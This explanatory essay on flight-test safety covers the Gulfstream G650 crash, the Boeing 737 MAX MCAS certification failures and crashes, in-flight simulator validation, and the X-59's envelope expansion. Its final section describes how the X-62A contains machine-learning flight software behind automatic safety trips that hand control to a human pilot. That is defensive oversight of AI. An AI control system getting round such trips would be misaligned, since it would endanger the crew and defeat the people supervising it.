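### A speed the aircraft could not reach

On the day of the accident, the crew was also trying to stop the aircraft from exceeding its target safety speed as it climbed through 35 feet. On 11 completed take-offs that morning, it exceeded the target by 4 to 12 knots. The targets were too low, but the team treated the excess speed as a matter of pilot technique.

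Since 2002, regulations have set the minimum safety speed at 1.13 times a reference stalling speed. Gulfstream chose exactly that minimum, then worked backwards to the lift-off speed using speed differences it had measured on an older jet, the G550.

This method came from the GIV, a jet the company certified in 1987. Its engineers worked forwards from the lowest speed at which the GIV could lift off and got a result slightly below the legal minimum, so they used the legal minimum and worked backwards from it. Nobody repeated the forward calculation for the G650. It would have given a speed above the legal minimum, which meant the aircraft could not achieve a speed that low. Lift-off measurements would also have revealed the problem, but the lead test engineer finished his draft report on them only about a week before the accident, and the performance group did not review them until a month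 after it. The NTSB thought the engineer's many other duties had probably delayed him.

After the accident, Gulfstream raised the safety speed for those conditions from 135 knots to 150. Dynamic pressure is 23% higher at 150 knots, so at 135 the wing needed a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight, which put it closer to a stall.

To keep the speed down, the pilots had to raise the nose further and sooner. The lead test engineer had told the crew to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees. This limit was not on the test cards, and he had not said how long it applied. Some engineers thought the 9-degree target applied until the aircraft left the ground, while some pilots thought they could exceed it earlier. The crew mentioned the 11-degree limit only once during the tests.

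Each time the aircraft was too fast, the pilot shortened his pause at 9 degrees on later runs. On the tenth run, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off, and probably only a short pause kept the aircraft from stalling. After the run, a flight test engineer watching the data in a trailer near the runway reported that the nose was "a little high". The pilot explained that he was trying to reach the target speed, and the tests continued.

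On the twelfth run the pilot did not pause at 9 degrees. The right wing stalled as the aircraft lifted off, and the stick shaker came on 1.7 seconds later. The wingtip hit the runway, and the aircraft slid off the side and struck a concrete structure, which ruptured a fuel tank. The four people aboard survived the impact but died in the fire that followed.

The hazard analysis rated engine-out take-offs as high risk. The hazard it listed was leaving the runway or touching the ground, to which it assigned a low probability. It did not list a stall at low height or an uncommanded roll, although the aircraft had already rolled on its own twice.

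The NTSB blamed an aggressive schedule as well as the engineering. Gulfstream wanted certification by the third quarter of 2011, and investigators found that its staff were reluctant to challenge assumptions or draw attention to odd aircraft behaviour that might slow the programme. It is hard to prove how much this pressure affected any one decision, but it is consistent with the quick explanations for both rolls and the failure to question the target speeds.

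### How the organisations responded

Gulfstream accepted full responsibility and suspended take-off and landing performance tests until the end of 2011. It began simulating the whole take-off to set speeds before flying them, and pilots tried the technique in a simulator first. Engineers also ran simulations at the test site, compared them with each take-off, and would halt testing if they could not explain a difference. The new stall warning accounts for height above the ground. Hazard analyses now include low-altitude stall, rate it catastrophic, and require at least a 1-degree margin between the warning and the predicted stall. The company kept its 6,000-foot guarantee by raising maximum take-off thrust by 5%, and the FAA certified the aircraft in September 2012.

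The NTSB made ten recommendations. It asked Gulfstream to have its safety management audited before its next major certification programme and to share what it had learned. It asked the FAA to address the possibility that other manufacturers were also overestimating the stall angle near the ground. It also asked the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee, an independent safety group, to help improve guidance for test operations and to make sure airports and fire crews know about high-risk tests in advance.

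In its 2021 order, the FAA tells test teams to keep checking their assumptions, allow enough time to evaluate each build-up test point, and update predictions with flight data when possible. It also warns against blindly reusing old risk plans. The FAA attributes the revision to a reorganisation and a new safety management system, so these provisions may not be a response to the Roswell accident. They cover certification flights, and the FAA only encourages manufacturers that regularly conduct such flights to adopt a matching process.

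## 2011 to 2026: the Boeing 737 MAX and a control system changed during flight testing

Gulfstream's engineers changed a stall prediction after a review board had accepted it, and the board did not meet again. During flight tests of the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers changed how a control system worked, but nobody updated the main analysis of how the system could fail. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people aboard.

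Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of the 737, which US regulators first certified in 1967. It applied to certify the first model, the MAX 8, in June 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the flight controls. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), traced the change through Boeing's documents in its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

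### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX's engines have larger fans than those of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation. The 737 sits low on its wheels, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher to keep them clear of the runway. At a high angle of attack, the housings around the engines produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during preliminary design that this happened at high angles of attack and mid-range Mach numbers.

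Regulators want tighter turns to require a harder pull on the control column, so that pilots don't tighten a turn by accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot of the older model pulls with 30 pounds of force to hold 1.6 g and 40 pounds to hold 2 g. If lift from the engine housings on the MAX reduces the pull needed at 2 g by 15 pounds but has no effect at 1.6 g, the pilot needs only 25 pounds to hold 2 g. If a gust then carries the aircraft a little past 1.6 g, a pilot still pulling with 30 pounds is pulling too hard, and the turn keeps tightening.

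Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Pilots of a 737 use the elevator for quick changes in pitch. They use the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface ahead of the elevator, to trim the aircraft so that it flies steadily with no force on the column. MCAS moved the stabiliser in the nose-down direction, so the pilot had to pull harder on the column. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

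Boeing designed the first version of the software for wind-up turns, in which a pilot steadily tightens a turn at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

### The change of 2016

Boeing's test crews found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near the stall at low speed. In March 2016 the company decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. An aircraft approaching a stall in straight flight is at about 1 g, so the engineers dropped the load-factor condition. The tail also produces less force at low speed, so they let the stabiliser move further.

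| | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High | High and low |
| Conditions for acting | High angle of attack and high load factor | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement each time | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Faults that could set it off | A false angle of attack, during a hard turn | A false angle of attack |

The 737 has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The first design also required a high load factor before MCAS could activate, and the revised design removed that safeguard. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft turns hard enough to meet the load-factor condition in one flight hour out of 10,000. Under the first design, an unintended activation would need both, which would happen about once in a billion hours. Under the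 revised design, the false reading is enough, so an unintended activation is 10,000 times more likely.

The larger movement may have looked harmless. The stabiliser's force is roughly proportional to its angle and to dynamic pressure, so 2.5 degrees at one speed produces about the same force as 0.6 degrees at twice that speed. But when MCAS pushes an aircraft into a descent, the aircraft speeds up and the same 2.5 degrees produces more force.

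MCAS could also activate repeatedly. If the pilot moved the stabiliser back with the trim switches on the control wheel and the angle of attack still read high, the software moved it nose-down again five seconds later. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement separately, so if the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be a degree further nose-down after every cycle. Boeing concluded that several unintended activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully retrim after each.

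### What Boeing reanalysed and what it didn't

Boeing recorded the requirements for the software in lettered revisions. Revision C covered only high speeds, like the MCAS Boeing had already fitted to a military tanker. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the MAX 8 with Revision E. JATR found that Boeing had not updated its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software. Boeing had decided that high speed was still the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not require a new assessment.

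The NTSB gives a slightly different account. It reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and that the rating stayed at "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Both accounts can be right if Boeing repeated the simulator check but not the written failure analysis.

The simulator check was also a poor test of the real failure. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it and watched how the pilots responded. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore faced one clear symptom instead of the several an airline crew would face.

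Another Boeing analysis covered faulty angle-of-attack sensors, but only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Engineers had rated that case catastrophic before MCAS existed, so they saw no need to revise the analysis when they added MCAS. But MCAS had also made a single false reading dangerous, and that is much more likely than the double failure.

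A fix made during testing creates a new design, which the earlier evidence may no longer cover. The analysis of Revision C assessed a tail movement of 0.6 degrees that required two conditions, so it was not evidence about a movement four times as large that one sensor could trigger just after take-off. Regression testing is meant to find such gaps.

The FAA's rules for new versions of existing aircraft had the same weakness. They require manufacturers to reassess what they change and whatever the change affects. The MAX kept the previous model's angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to reassess the sensors even though they affected MCAS. JATR recommended that regulators also examine anything that affects a change.

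### The four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, test pilots who deliberately trigger a failure wait before correcting it, to allow for the time an airline pilot would need. The wait is often four seconds, one to recognise the failure and three to react. Boeing used these figures to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

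The first design stopped at 0.6 degrees even if the pilot was slow to respond. The revised one would continue for about nine seconds, to 2.5 degrees, so it depended more on the pilot responding quickly.

JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time goes back to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly watched their autopilots. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for failures that the pilots expected. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. This single response doesn't show how long pilots take on average, but a safety assessment has to cover slow pilots too.

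Boeing had also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally validating them. On those aircraft a false reading caused distracting warnings, but on the MAX it also moved the tail.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but JATR found that Boeing's descriptions of it were scattered among several documents and went to disconnected groups within the agency. Neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, because the tanker already had it. JATR disagreed, because the MAX version differed in important ways and used the stabiliser to change the feel of the column, and the regulations were not written with that use in mind. The team thought that a formal FAA review of this use would probably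 have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

The FAA allows manufacturers' employees to approve some work on its behalf. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing organisation that did delegated work had about 1,500 people. JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

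Around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. As a result, the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need did not fully understand the system. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

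### Lion Air 610

In October 2018, mechanics fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX 8 in Indonesia, according to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, the country's accident investigation agency. The NTSB, citing the preliminary report, says the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the next two flights. On the first of those flights, the stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were too low.

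When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back, and the software acted again several times before they noticed the pattern. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor driving the stabiliser. He turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They reported some of the warnings afterward, but the maintenance log entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the sensor.

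Another crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta on 29 October as flight 610 and had the same false readings. They countered the first two nose-down movements, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up each time, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

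The MAX continued to fly, but on 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling crews when to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 left Addis Ababa. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The same warnings followed, and when the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed back only part of the movement, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. He countered the second movement fully, but not the rest of the first.

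The crew then moved the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed. MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. With the motor off, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel in the cockpit, which becomes harder to turn as the speed rises and as the stabiliser gets further out of trim. JATR found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this resistance, so pilots who practised in it would not have learned how hard the wheel could be to turn.

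The flight recorder showed two brief nose-up commands through the electric motor about 32 seconds before the crash, so the crew had apparently switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and the nose dropped. All 157 people aboard died. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days later, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

### Where the inquiries disagree

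The investigators agree on what MCAS did but give different weight to the pilots, the mechanics and the design. Indonesia's final report found that design and certification shortcomings had combined with maintenance problems and pilot errors (Creedy, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, 2019). Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, saw the same report mainly as confirming failures by Boeing and the FAA (quoted in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019).

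The earlier Lion Air flight is the best evidence that pilots could have saved the aircraft, but its crew needed several activations to work out what was happening. The NTSB found that the crews of all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Pilot error can help explain one accident, but all three crews departing from Boeing's assumption is strong evidence that the assumption was wrong.

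Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS and attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB thought instead that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The cause matters for preventing sensor failures, but either way the design was dangerous because it could not tolerate one false reading.

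Officials in Washington disagreed about the certification process. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process, but that its limitations led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. Responding to these findings, the leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2021) called the process itself deeply flawed.

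The two conclusions are compatible. If people can follow a process and still certify this design, that process probably needs more repair than one they have broken. But Boeing admitted that its pilots deceived the FAA, so "followed the process" is too generous a description. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

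### The redesign and the 2020 test flights

The FAA listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues it had to resolve. In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS:

- It acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It acts only once in response to a false reading.
- It never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column.

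The first change alone would have stopped MCAS from acting on both accident flights, where the sensors differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. But when two sensors disagree, the system can't tell which one is wrong, so the aircraft has to fly on without MCAS. For the original certification, Boeing had tested wind-up turns with the speed trim system (which includes MCAS) switched off, but only to 1.6 g. During the JATR review, Boeing flew them to about 2 g and found nothing unsafe.

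FAA pilots and engineers flight-tested the redesigned aircraft from 29 June to 1 July 2020. FAA head Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew it himself on 30 September, and the agency lifted its grounding order on 18 November. Engineers could use these flights to check how the new software behaved, but simulators were safer for testing how pilots would respond if it failed.

According to Aerospace America, the NTSB had asked Boeing to do such tests before the MAX returned to service and to include every alert that a failure would produce. After an investigation prompted by whistleblowers, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times. If they were right, the FAA had weaker evidence about the assumption on pilot reactions that had failed in both crashes. The redesign still reduces the harm from a slow response,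 because MCAS no longer activates repeatedly after a false reading and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### The 2020 law, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and to evaluate how crews will respond to their systems. It also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner whose crew-alerting system did not meet the latest standards. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, were not certified in time. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for them but required changes to the whole MAX fleet.

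The FAA certified the MAX 7 in 2026 (Werner, August 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, more than five years after its first flight. The MAX 10 is the first airliner to meet the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Its test programme included nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. If a given failure never occurs in 2,000 hours, the 3/N rule implies only that it probably occurs less than about once in 700 hours.

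The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system designed to handle false readings. Pilots will also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, such as the stick shaker that ran throughout the Lion Air flight before the crash. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly built MAX aircraft must have both features from October 2027, and airlines must add them to existing aircraft by October 2029. The Canadian airline WestJet expects to receive the first MAX 10 in early 2027 if Canada's regulator approves it, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

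## From 2022: comparing the aircraft with its simulator during the flight

Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce how hard the MAX's trim wheel could be to turn. Flight-test engineers look for such errors by comparing the simulator with the aircraft. They used to take their predictions from fixed figures in the test plan, but they can now run the simulation in the control room and compare it with telemetry while the pilot is still flying the test point.

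### The 2-degree band

*Outcome-Based Framework for Online Model Validation and Risk Awareness* (Jurado and McGehee, 2022) describes how Air Force test teams compare an aircraft with its simulator during flight, and proposes a different method. Teams currently set a continuation criterion, the largest acceptable difference between the two, for quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip angle, load factor, and roll, pitch and yaw rates.

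The paper's example is a sideslip test in a T-38C, a supersonic trainer. The pilot uses the rudder to hold the nose to one side while the aircraft keeps a steady heading. The control room plots the measured sideslip against the simulator's value, with a band of 2 degrees on either side. If the measurements leave the band, the team may have to review the data after landing before moving to the next test point.

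A band is easy to read during a flight, but it does not show why the aircraft differs from the simulator. In a steady sideslip, the rudder's turning effect balances the aircraft's directional stability. Suppose the simulator predicts 8 degrees of sideslip and the aircraft reaches 10.7. Either directional stability 25% lower than expected or a rudder 33% more powerful would explain the difference. The lower stability would reduce by about 13% the roll rate at which inertia coupling makes the aircraft diverge in yaw, but the stronger rudder would not change it.

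The band can also miss the more dangerous of these faults. If the pilot uses half as much rudder, the 25% loss of stability produces a sideslip of 5.3 degrees instead of 4. That is inside the band, so the team would continue.

Jurado and McGehee object that teams choose their thresholds by habit. No aircraft matches its simulator exactly, so a team has to accept some difference, but a threshold of 2 degrees isn't tied to any known chance of losing control.

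### Looking for a simulated version that matches

They propose checking whether the aircraft matches any version that engineers have already simulated, and whether that version was safe. Designers of flight-control systems run these simulations anyway, because wind-tunnel data are never perfect and they need to check that their system still works when the aircraft's stability differs from the best estimate.

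They describe stability with quantities called stability derivatives. Directional stability is one of these: the yawing moment that the air produces per degree of sideslip. It varies with flight conditions, so engineers plot it as a curve. The method has four steps:

1. Before the flight, engineers shift and rotate the simulator's curve in many ways. Each altered curve represents a slightly different aircraft. They simulate the planned manoeuvres with each one and record whether it departs from controlled flight. They then plot every version as a point, with its shift on one axis and its rotation on the other, and draw a boundary around the safe ones. Jurado and McGehee call the region inside it the Knowledge Envelope.
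2. During the flight, software estimates the real aircraft's stability derivatives from its measured motion. Engineers have known how to do this for a long time, but control rooms seldom do it.
3. The software finds the shift and rotation that bring the simulator's curve closest to the estimates from flight.
4. It also calculates how uncertain that shift and rotation are. The test continues if the whole range of uncertainty lies inside the Knowledge Envelope.

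The third step fits the equation

t = R(θ)n + b + ε

Here n is a point on the simulator's curve and t is the matching estimate from flight. R(θ) rotates the point through an angle θ, b shifts it, and ε is random measurement noise. The software chooses the θ and b that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the two sets of points.

### Three simulated flights

Jurado and McGehee tried the method on three simulated flights of an invented fighter-sized aircraft. They designed all three flights to make the sideslip leave the 2-degree band, so the team would have received the same warning each time.

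In the first, the best fit was a rotation of −0.1 degrees and a shift of −1 unit. The region with a 99.9% chance of containing the true values lay well inside the Knowledge Envelope. Engineers had therefore almost certainly already simulated this version of the aircraft without a departure, so the test could continue.

The second flight needed almost no rotation, 0.03 degrees, but a shift of −2 units. The best estimate was inside the Knowledge Envelope, but part of the 99.9% region was outside. Jurado and McGehee estimated at least a 0.01% chance that the aircraft was one of the versions that departed. This minimum is lower than the 0.1% chance of being outside the region because most of that 0.1% lies in other directions, where the aircraft would still be safe. For two normally distributed quantities, the region extends about 3.7 standard deviations from its centre. The chance of being beyond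 a straight boundary that just touches it is about 0.01%, and the chance grows as more of the region crosses the boundary.

The method still uses a threshold, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That threshold is now a probability of losing control, which a review board can discuss more usefully than a threshold of 2 degrees of sideslip.

On the third flight, the best fit was a rotation of 0.12 degrees and a shift of 1.5 units. Again, this estimate was inside the Knowledge Envelope, but part of its uncertainty region was outside. This time, though, no shift or rotation made the simulator's curve match the shape of the estimates from flight. The following invented figures for directional stability show the difference.

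| Angle of attack | Simulator | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10 | 8.1 | 11 |
| 10° | 9 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 15° | 7 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 20° | 4 | 2.1 | 5 |

Aircraft A matches the simulator's curve after a shift of −2 units, with an error of only 0.1 at each point. For aircraft B the best shift is only −0.5, but the shifted curve misses every measurement by 1.5 units, which noise cannot explain if the measurements are normally accurate to about 0.1. Nobody simulated a curve of B's shape, so its small average difference from the simulator, which would put it nearer the centre of the Knowledge Envelope than A, is misleading.

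Engineers can detect this with a statistical test that compares the remaining errors with the expected noise. They can also watch the uncertainty, which normally shrinks as measurements accumulate during the manoeuvre but may grow if no version of the simulator fits. On the second flight, more data might have settled whether the aircraft was safe, but on the third the team had no valid prediction to test. Jurado and McGehee write that such a team is expanding the Knowledge Envelope in flight, and the sensible response is to stop and correct the simulator.

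The three flights demonstrate the method on invented data, and only in cases where the old criterion would have stopped the test. A harder trial would include cases in which the aircraft has lost much of its stability but a small sideslip stays inside the band, because that is where the new method could prevent an accident.

The probabilities also depend on the simulator correctly predicting which versions depart. If it leaves out ice on the wing or structural bending, an aircraft can match a "safe" version and still be in danger. For instance, measurements of directional stability would probably give no sign of abrupt flutter.

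### The X-59's first two flights

Lockheed Martin built the X-59 for NASA to test whether a long, thin aircraft can fly faster than sound without making a loud sonic boom. The United States has banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973 because of the noise. The aircraft is 99 feet long and has a wingspan of 29.5 feet (Ozoroski, 2026, *Quesst Mission Overview for LaRC Alumni Association*). It has a fighter's landing gear and a trainer's ejection seat, which reduced the cost and time needed to qualify new parts. Before the first flight, crews taxied it at increasing speeds to check the brakes, flight controls and telemetry.

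NASA pilot Nils Larson first flew the X-59 on 28 October 2025, reaching 230 mph and 12,000 feet in a 67-minute flight. Mechanics then removed the engine, part of the tail, the seat and more than 70 panels for inspection, and put them back. The aircraft also received new software, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026).

NASA (2026) planned to begin the second flight by repeating 230 mph at 12,000 feet, to check that the aircraft still performed as expected after this work. The pilot would go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet only after this check. If he had flown the new condition first and the measurements had differed from the prediction, engineers would not have known whether the cause was the prediction or the reassembled aircraft. They already had measurements from the repeated condition to compare with.

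The new condition was also a smaller step than it looks. Air is thinner at 20,000 feet, so both conditions correspond to about 165 knots equivalent airspeed, and the aerodynamic forces would have stayed nearly the same while the Mach number rose from about 0.32 to 0.37.

On 20 March 2026 a warning light came on while the pilot, Jim Less, was climbing towards the first test point. He landed nine minutes after take-off without flying either condition (Wall, 2026, *2nd-ever test flight of NASA's 'quiet' X-59 supersonic jet cut short by glitch*). Engineers found that the warning was false because the indicator's instrumentation had been installed incorrectly. The aircraft flew again on 26 and 27 March (Aviation Week, 2026).

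Less said the flight had been "just like the simulator", but nine minutes, including take-off and landing, could confirm only a little of the simulation. The false alarm delayed the programme by six days, a small delay to accept for a rule that the pilot lands first and engineers find the cause afterwards.

### From 230 mph to Mach 1.4

The table lists the highest speed and altitude on the main flights. The equivalent airspeeds assume a standard atmosphere and that the aircraft reached both maximums at the same time, which is uncertain for 3 April.

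| Date | Speed | Altitude | Mach number | Equivalent airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 230 mph | 12,000 ft | 0.32 | 165 knots |
| 3 April 2026 | 460 mph | 20,000 ft | 0.65 | 290 knots |
| 10 and 14 April 2026 | 627 mph | 43,000 ft | 0.95 | 250 knots |
| 5 June 2026 | 713 mph | 43,400 ft | 1.1 | 290 knots |
| 12 June 2026 | 925 mph | 55,000 ft | 1.4 | 280 knots |

The 3 April flight was the first with the wheels up, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Jet Shows Streamlined Profile In Wheels-Up Flights* (2026). Crews usually leave an experimental aircraft's landing gear down on its earliest flights. The aircraft then climbed to 32,000 feet on 7 April and 43,000 feet on 10 April, according to *NASA* (2026) on the Greek news site Liberal.gr.

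From April to June the Mach number more than doubled, but the equivalent airspeed stayed between about 250 and 290 knots because the team flew the aircraft higher as it went faster. This exposed the aircraft to the effects of higher Mach numbers without much higher dynamic pressure, so engineers would have had fewer possible causes to consider if something unexpected happened. Other tests have to cover high speeds at low altitude, where the air loads are greatest.

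The highest Mach number reached rose by about 0.3 between 3 and 14 April, then by 0.15 to cross the speed of sound, then by 0.3 again. A smaller step makes sense near Mach 1, where shock waves form and the X-1's elevator lost its effect. These are only the highest figures for each date, and a pilot can fly several test points on the way to them.

The team also waited more than seven weeks between Mach 0.95 and Mach 1.1, and during that time went back to lower and slower flights, with the landing gear both up and down. An aircraft flies at a higher angle of attack when it is slow, so a safe flight at Mach 0.95 does not show that the aircraft will handle well on the approach to landing. Strain gauges measured the forces on the structure, and the team reviewed its progress in late May, according to NASA (2026).

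The subsonic measurements closely matched predictions, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA prepares X-59 for first supersonic flight after completing subsonic testing*. But some manoeuvres set off cockpit alerts, and the team planned to adjust the software's thresholds before going supersonic. NASA and Lockheed Martin said the alerts did not affect safety. Engineers routinely adjust thresholds they have set too cautiously, but Gulfstream's team also raised a warning threshold because the warning was interrupting tests. Such a change is safe only if engineers have checked where the real limit lies.

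On 5 June Less flew the aircraft at Mach 1.1 for the first time, on an 81-minute flight that tested how it handled below and above the speed of sound, according to NASA (2026). A week later the aircraft reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions it will need for its noise tests. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions* reported that months of performance testing remained.

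That last step of Mach 0.3 was nearly as large as the X-1A's first step in 1953. The X-59's engineers had better reasons to take it, because their simulation had matched the earlier flights and they had designed the aircraft for Mach 1.4.

### What has happened since June

Reaching Mach 1.4 did not clear every condition below it. On the 25th flight, the aircraft flew at Mach 1.2 and about 49,000 feet, below the speed and altitude it had already reached. Much of the later work has filled in the envelope this way, including at low altitudes and speeds.

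By then the team was using what NASA calls a "real-time digital twin", which compares flight data with simulated predictions. dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* reports NASA's statement that the aircraft's motion closely matched the simulations and that it had shown no unexpected instability or excessive vibration. NASA's project manager, Cathy Bahm, said every test point had validated the models.

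This is good news about the design, but the statement includes no figures for the differences or for the difference at which the team would stop. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a close match means half a degree of sideslip or nearly 2 degrees. The statement also does not indicate that the twin estimates stability derivatives, as Jurado and McGehee recommend.

The X-59 made six flights between 22 and 25 September, its busiest week, and reached Mach 1.53, according to dpa-AFX's *Quiet Supersonic Aircraft X-59 Hits A New Top Speed* (2026). That brought the total to 38. The team then stopped for about three weeks of maintenance and a systems review, which also gives analysts time to catch up.

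In May, NASA expected the X-59 to reach its planned maximums of Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet during the block of flights that began in June. After the September flights, its highest speed was still Mach 1.53. By late November, NASA had taken ownership of the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin was to continue supporting the flight tests as the programme moved towards measuring the aircraft's noise (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*).

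NASA has not yet tested the project's most important prediction, that people on the ground will hear a thump of about 75 decibels on a scale of perceived loudness. On the early supersonic flights, an F-15 flew alongside to observe the X-59, and the F-15's sonic booms covered any sound the X-59 made. In the next phase, researchers will measure the X-59's shock waves in the air and its noise on the ground, and compare both with the calculations.

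### Machine-learning pilots in the X-62A

The X-59's engineers could predict how their aircraft should respond to its controls, but the US Air Force has also flight-tested software whose choices its engineers find hard to predict. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Machine-learning software learns patterns from data or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

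Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, explains in an interview with Prince in *The AI Test Force* that written rules suit predictable tasks, such as holding a car at a steady speed, but are hard to write for driving through Manhattan traffic. Machine learning can handle such situations, but it is hard to examine how it reaches its decisions, and it may act differently when given the same task twice.

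This weakens the evidence from a successful test point. Software that does something unsafe in 5% of attempts at a manoeuvre would still complete ten attempts safely about 60% of the time. Engineers would also find it hard to predict what the software would do in a slightly different situation.

The school solved this by limiting what the software could do to the aircraft. The X-62A has a safety system that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers had proven this system in the late 1990s. The school gave the aircraft new computers in 2022 but did not change the safety trips, so the earlier evidence about them still applied.

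The limits have to be some distance short of the real danger. If the angle of attack is rising at 20 degrees a second and the system takes 0.3 seconds to act, the aircraft will go at least 6 degrees past the limit. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, says that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong for a moment before they slowly improve.

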